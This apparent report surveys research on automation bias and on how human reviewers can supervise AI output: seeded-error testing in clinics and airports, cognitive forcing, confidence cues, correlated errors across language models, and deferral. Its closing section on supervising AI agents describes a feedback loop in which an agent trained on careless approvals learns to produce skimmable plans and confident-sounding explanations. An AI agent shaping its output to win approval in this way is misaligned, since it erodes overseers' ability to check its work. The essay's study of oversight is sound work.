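A seeded error must never reach a patient or a market. This is easy for airports, because the fake gun is only an image on the screener's display. Elsewhere a mistake can be expensive, as Knight Capital found when it accidentally used test data in live trading.

A clinic should therefore never alter a real patient's current plan. It can add a copy of an old case containing a planted error, under an invented identity with no treatment appointment, and configure the treatment machine to refuse any plan with that identity. The software should reveal the error as soon as the reviewer decides, then remove the plan from the queue. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the seeded plans and check every evening that they are all gone.

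Planting a steering error in traffic is unsafe, so companies have to test drivers in a simulator or on a closed track. Drivers then know that something may happen, so they will probably do better than on an ordinary trip. A trading firm can test traders by planting errors in a copy of the trading system that isn't connected to an exchange.

Staff should know that seeding happens and why, but not when or in which cases. If they discovered a secret programme, they might stop trusting their managers. The invented patients also need believable histories, or reviewers will learn to recognise the fakes, as screeners do with some of the false guns. The clinic can check for this occasionally by showing reviewers a mixture of real and seeded plans and asking which are which. If they guess better than chance, the seeded plans are not realistic enough.

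Scores based on only a few seeded errors can also be unfair. Suppose the clinic retrains everyone who catches fewer than 14 of 20 seeded errors. A reviewer whose true detection rate is 80% has a 9% chance of scoring below 14 by chance alone. In a team of six such reviewers, the chance that at least one will is 42%. A low score should therefore lead to a conversation and a second set of cases, with retraining only if the second score is also low. Everyone should get errors of similar difficulty. Managers should not use the scores to set pay or dismiss people, since that would give staff a reason to warn each other about the seeded errors.

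Airports assess screeners' scores every month, according to Becker and colleagues. Clinics cannot judge people that often, because a physicist who reviews 1,000 plans a year would see fewer than two seeded errors a month. They can instead retrain people after events such as a long absence, a major software update, or a real error that got past the reviewers.

### An illustrative year for a team that reviews treatment plans

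The following programme is an untested illustration. It assumes that a team of six physicists reviews 6,000 plans a year, spending five minutes on each, and that the software gets one plan in 1,000 wrong. About six wrong plans would reach the team each year.

| When | What each physicist does | Hours a year | What the clinic learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Reviews 28 archived plans, 14 of them wrong | 2.5 | Detection rate and needless objections before training |
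| February for three physicists, April for the others | Takes a course on the software's limits and practises with varied failures of every function | 8 | Which errors are hardest to notice |
| March | Reviews 28 different archived plans, 14 of them wrong | 2.5 | Whether the trained physicists improved more than the untrained ones |
| June and November | Takes part in an unannounced drill in which a colleague presses for the release of a doubtful plan | 2 | Whether managers support a decision to stop |
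| September | Takes a refresher on the errors the team has missed most often | 2 | Whether those errors are still a problem |
| December | Reviews a third set of 28 archived plans, 14 of them wrong | 2.5 | Change since January |
| Every month | Judges one archived case from the scan and records before seeing the software's plan | 6 | Whether unassisted judgement is getting worse |
| Every quarter | Makes one plan by hand for an archived case | 12 | Whether the team could work without the software |
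| All year | Meets about 20 seeded plans among the real ones | 1.7 | Detection rate during ordinary work |

To keep the March comparison fair, the clinic should choose at random who takes the course first and hold back everyone's January results until after the March test. Each group of three would review 42 wrong plans in March, so the comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 60% against 87%. The comparison between January and December is more sensitive because the whole team reviews 84 wrong plans each time, but it has no untrained group and depends on the two sets being equally difficult.

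The clinic would retrain a physicist who caught fewer than 14 of 20 seeded errors and then did badly on a second set. Anyone away for more than three months would review a practice set before approving plans alone. If the engineers changed the software, the whole team would practise on failures of the new version before using it on patients. If a dangerous error got through, everyone would practise on similar cases within a month.

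The programme would take each physicist about 39 hours a year, or 235 for the team, compared with the 500 hours the team spends on ordinary reviews. Nearly half of the training time goes to manual work, which has the least certain benefit, so the clinic could cut it if unassisted performance held up. If the programme raised the detection rate from 60% to 80%, the team would catch an average of 1.2 more wrong plans a year, or one for about every 200 hours of training. That could be worthwhile if the plan would have injured someone, unless an automatic check could have stopped it with less work.

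## What helps besides training?

A clinic can also change what its physicists see, when they see it and which plans reach them. These changes affect every review and don't depend on physicists remembering a course. The measures researchers have tested bring modest gains, mostly in experiments with laypeople, and some make people more likely to accept the errors that a system makes with high confidence.

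### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes people reach their own judgement before they see the system's. The term also covers delays and questions that interrupt someone about to accept an answer.

The best-known evidence for delaying an AI's advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which 199 people tried to make meals lower in carbohydrates with help from a simulated AI. Some saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait for the advice or click to request it. Those who had to do this accepted wrong advice less often, although they still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

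Later results are less encouraging. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help in the heart-sound experiment, where participants gave up good answers. In a trial by Everett and colleagues that *AI Consilium* (2026) cites, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. However, physicians and AI together did not prove better than the AI alone.

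In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions unaided and with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. But having their own answer gave them only weak protection against the model's errors. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% interval 51.0 to 78.4).

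Approving an AI agent's work often means approving its plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two questions about such plans with 214 people, who reviewed an AI-written plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After a first look, one group identified an assumption behind a step. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

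People asked to identify an assumption accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if group, not with people given no question. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, however, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no question. The adjusted results also reverse the raw difference between faulty and sound plans, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until they settle this, the experiment is weak evidence for either question. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so staff preferences are a poor way to choose between such prompts.

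The main drawback of cognitive forcing is the time it takes. If the physicist needed ten minutes to judge the target and margins from the scan, doing so for all 6,000 of her team's plans would take 1,000 hours a year, twice as long as the ordinary reviews. The clinic could reserve cognitive forcing for the most dangerous treatments, or use it on a random tenth of plans, which would take 100 hours a year.

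### Cues about the case at hand

A system can also indicate which of its outputs need a closer look. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several such cues in *Beyond Predictions*. They asked 272 people to judge whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Each person made 40 judgements and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI's predictions were right 80% of the time.

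| What people saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. To produce the figure for similar people, the researchers trained a second program to sort cases by where the AI tended to go wrong. This figure's 2.5-point advantage over the prediction alone could easily be due to chance.

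When the cues were misleading, both made people more likely to follow wrong predictions. In four of the 40 cases, the AI was wrong but its confidence and its record on similar people both looked good. People's odds of following these predictions were about 2.8 times as high with the confidence score as with the bare prediction, and 1.9 times as high with the similar-case figure. In four other cases, the AI was wrong and the cues gave a warning. The confidence score then reduced the odds by 39%, and the similar-case figure reduced them by 45%.

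*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which applies the same study to medicine, calls the similar-case figure especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The 2025 results do not support this. The figure may have done less harm than the confidence score in those cases, but people would have been better off with neither.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found the same weakness in a study of 184 people. Participants solved 20 logic puzzles, saw AI advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answers. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels correctly indicated whether it was right, but by only 2 points when they were misleading. A real system cannot guarantee that its labels will never mislead, since even answers with a well-founded confidence of 95% are wrong one time in 20.

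Similar-case figures are also hard to produce when errors are rare. If the planning software has made no known errors in 50 similar patients, its true error rate for such patients could still be almost 6%. For plan 2,001, the figure would probably be falsely reassuring, because the software has no record of the operation and would compare the patient with people who had not had one.

### A traffic light for physicians

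The best test of such cues with physicians is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a serious error in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each case.

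The software set the light by averaging three AI models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. One model was GPT-5.1, which made the recommendations, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from other companies. Under the registered plan, an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy gave a red light, 100% gave green, and anything in between gave orange.

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the two cues together help when half of the recommendations are wrong, but the trial cannot show which cue was responsible. Behzad and colleagues' results suggest it was the traffic light. The score covers both sound and faulty recommendations, so part of the gain could come from better use of good advice.

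The traffic light probably looked better in the study than it would in ordinary use, because the models were rating errors that the researchers had planted. In a clinic, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own errors, and the gap in its knowledge that caused a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to rate that diagnosis highly.

Adding two other models might not correct one model's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Between human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging three equally good models makes the typical error only about 8% smaller than one model's, compared with 42% if their errors were independent.

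Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer. Even a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

A dissenting model can be useful even when most models agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A warning that appeared whenever any model disagreed would catch more errors than one based on an average, but it would also cause more false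 alarms.

A light can do more harm than good if the models share too many errors. Suppose a physician catches 60% of errors without a light, 90% when the light gives a warning and 30% when it is green. If the light is green for 20% of the errors, the physician catches 78%. If the models share so many mistakes that it is green for 70% of the errors, the physician catches only 48%. With these numbers, the light is harmful once it is green for more than half of the errors. A hospital should therefore test the light on the system's own past mistakes before using it.

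### Explanations that people can check

An explanation helps a supervisor catch errors if it makes the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), a line marking the AI's proposed route through a difficult maze helped people reject wrong answers, because they could follow it and see whether it crossed a wall. In an easy maze, people could find the way out almost as quickly without the line.

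Many explanations of an AI's output don't help people check it. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, argue that physicians cannot verify a diagnosis with the usual explanation techniques, such as highlighting the areas of an image that most influenced the AI or scoring each input for its influence. A highlighted patch shows which part of the image influenced the AI, but a radiologist still has to decide whether the patch is a tumour.

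*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not make their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. People who put more effort into checking advice were less complacent when it was wrong. However, in an experiment with written cases, a language model's reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors.

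A sentence confirming that the plan meets every dose limit would only repeat what the physicist can read on the summary page. Showing the scan date next to the date of the patient's last operation would let her find the error in seconds. That display is harder to build because it needs a link to the surgical records, and with that link the software could reject outdated scans by itself.

### How much to automate, and when to hand work back

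Designers can also leave more of the task to people. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on how much of a task to automate. As long as the system worked, people with more automation performed better and usually had less work. When it failed, they performed worse than people with less automation and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action.

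Keeping that choice with a person is not always safer. Suppose that letting the software choose prevents two human errors per 1,000 plans, but lowers the chance that the physicist catches the one error the software makes in those plans from 60% to 30%. For every 1,000 plans, the clinic avoids two human errors and misses an average of 0.3 more software errors. The change is worthwhile unless a software error does more than about seven times as much harm as a human error.

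Another option is to automate the task but return it to people at intervals. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the flight simulation in which Parasuraman had first demonstrated complacency. Automation monitored the engine gauges for three half-hour sessions, but halfway through the second, some participants took over for ten minutes. Until then, all groups had caught few of the automation's failures. Afterwards, those who had taken over caught significantly more than those who had not. Returning the task only to people who were monitoring badly also worked.

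This is good evidence that a short period of manual work can restore attention within a single session, but it does not show that making one plan by hand every quarter would keep a physicist alert for months. Handing work back also adds risk, because people make their own mistakes during the manual period, and on the road each handover could itself cause a crash.

Breaks are simpler to arrange. EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by a break from the images of at least ten minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners continue for up to an hour in a four-month field study. Screeners detected fake threats at a stable rate when workloads were low or average. When bags arrived quickly, however, they sped up and missed more threats as time went on. Limiting hours may therefore do little if managers let the number of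 cases per hour rise. Limiting either one costs money, because the employer needs more staff for the same work.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Learning to defer, in which people see only the cases the system is unsure of, can save much more of their time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested this with questions on science, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and majority votes of laypeople were right 49.9% of the time. Combining the two according to their confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

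The people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so sorting the questions perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to almost 78%. But the AI's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception questions its confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart, so most of the errors that people could have corrected never reached them.

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions on which its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, so the study does not show that seeing two answers helps people correct the AI's mistakes. Experts might do better than these laypeople, and a different model might have more informative confidence scores.

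If a clinic's software passes on only its low-confidence plans for review, the benefit depends on how many of the errors are among them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 treatment plans are wrong, and a physicist who reviews them all catches three. If she instead reviews only the 500 plans with the lowest confidence, and five of the errors are among them, one in 100 of the plans she sees is wrong, and her detection rate might rise from 30% to 60%. She would still catch three errors, in a twentieth of the time. If only one error is among the 500, she would catch 0.6 on average at the same rate, and nine wrong plans would reach patients unreviewed.

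Plan 2,001 would probably be one of the nine. The old scan is clear and the plan meets every limit, so nothing in the software's data would lower its confidence. A clinic that sorts plans this way should use part of the time it saves to check a random sample of the high-confidence plans, because otherwise it cannot know how many of them are wrong.

### Monitoring a whole fleet or hospital network

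A supervisor who sees one case at a time can hardly notice that a system is getting worse. Suppose an update to the planning software raises its error rate from one plan in 1,000 to one in 200. A physicist who reviews 1,000 plans a year and catches 30% of errors would catch one about every eight months. She would have an 88% chance of catching none in the first month.

A network of 50 clinics, each with 6,000 plans a year, reviews 25,000 plans a month. If every physicist reports the errors she catches, the update would raise the average from 7.5 reports a month to 37.5. If the network investigated whenever it received 16 or more reports in a month, it would almost certainly discover the problem in the first month, and chance alone would trigger an investigation only about once in 18 years. But about 87 wrong plans would get past the physicists in that first month. Counting reports every day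 would shorten the delay, but the first patients would still depend on local review.

This method also fails if physicists correct plans without reporting them, or if nobody can see the fault. Cognitive forcing can provide a second signal, because it records people's judgements before the system influences them. Suppose doctors and an AI each classify scans as normal or abnormal, with independent errors. If the doctors are right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, they agree on 66% of scans. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, they agree on only 54%. That drop would be clear to a hospital with 1,000 scans from before the change and 1,000 from after, but one doctor with 40 from each period could easily mistake it for chance. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed the AI's decline, but a hospital could have detected it by comparing their first answers with the AI's.

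These calculations show what pooled data can reveal, but they do not test a working programme. Hospitals would have to record errors in the same way and link plans to what later happened to patients. The monitoring team would also need the authority to suspend the software everywhere, as a trading firm needs a kill switch.

### Proposals for supervising AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of measures for AI agents, many adapted from older research, but did not test any of them. Some would change how the agent works, by having it stop for approval before consequential actions, present related changes together for review, and run automatic checks on anything that does not need human judgement. Others apply to the organisation, such as breaks, rotation between tasks, and a rule that nobody approves work they benefit from. The table compares some of these measures with the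 closest evidence.

| Proposal | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation | Buçinca and colleagues; heart sounds | People accepted less wrong advice in the first experiment, but accuracy did not improve in the second |
| Answer a question about the agent's plan before approving it | Ghosh and colleagues | No clear benefit over having no question |
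| Plant known errors in the agent's work | Becker and colleagues | People found more targets of the kind that the researchers had added |
| Rotate between assisted and unassisted work | Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy | People caught more failures after ten minutes of manual work |
| Enforce breaks | Buser and colleagues | Detection stayed stable for up to an hour, except at high workload |
| Track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant | No direct test | Unknown |
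| Keep reviewers separate from those who benefit from approval | No direct test | Unknown |

Only Ghosh and colleagues used anything like an agent's plan, and their participants reviewed short writing tasks. Some indirect evidence supports tracking review times, because programmers who fixed an agent's hidden defects spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who did not. But supervisors may also get faster with practice, so a short review justifies a closer look but doesn't prove carelessness.

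Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, careless approvals reward plans that are easy to skim and explanations that sound confident, which make careful review less likely. To detect this, the researchers suggest tracking whether an agent's style changes as its supervisor tires. This method is new and untested, but the warning is a good reason for developers not to treat every approval as evidence that the work was correct.

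Tracking supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could use the data to judge performance. People might then change their behaviour to suit the measure. A reviewer who knows her manager counts the minutes she spends on a plan can leave it open on the screen while she does something else.
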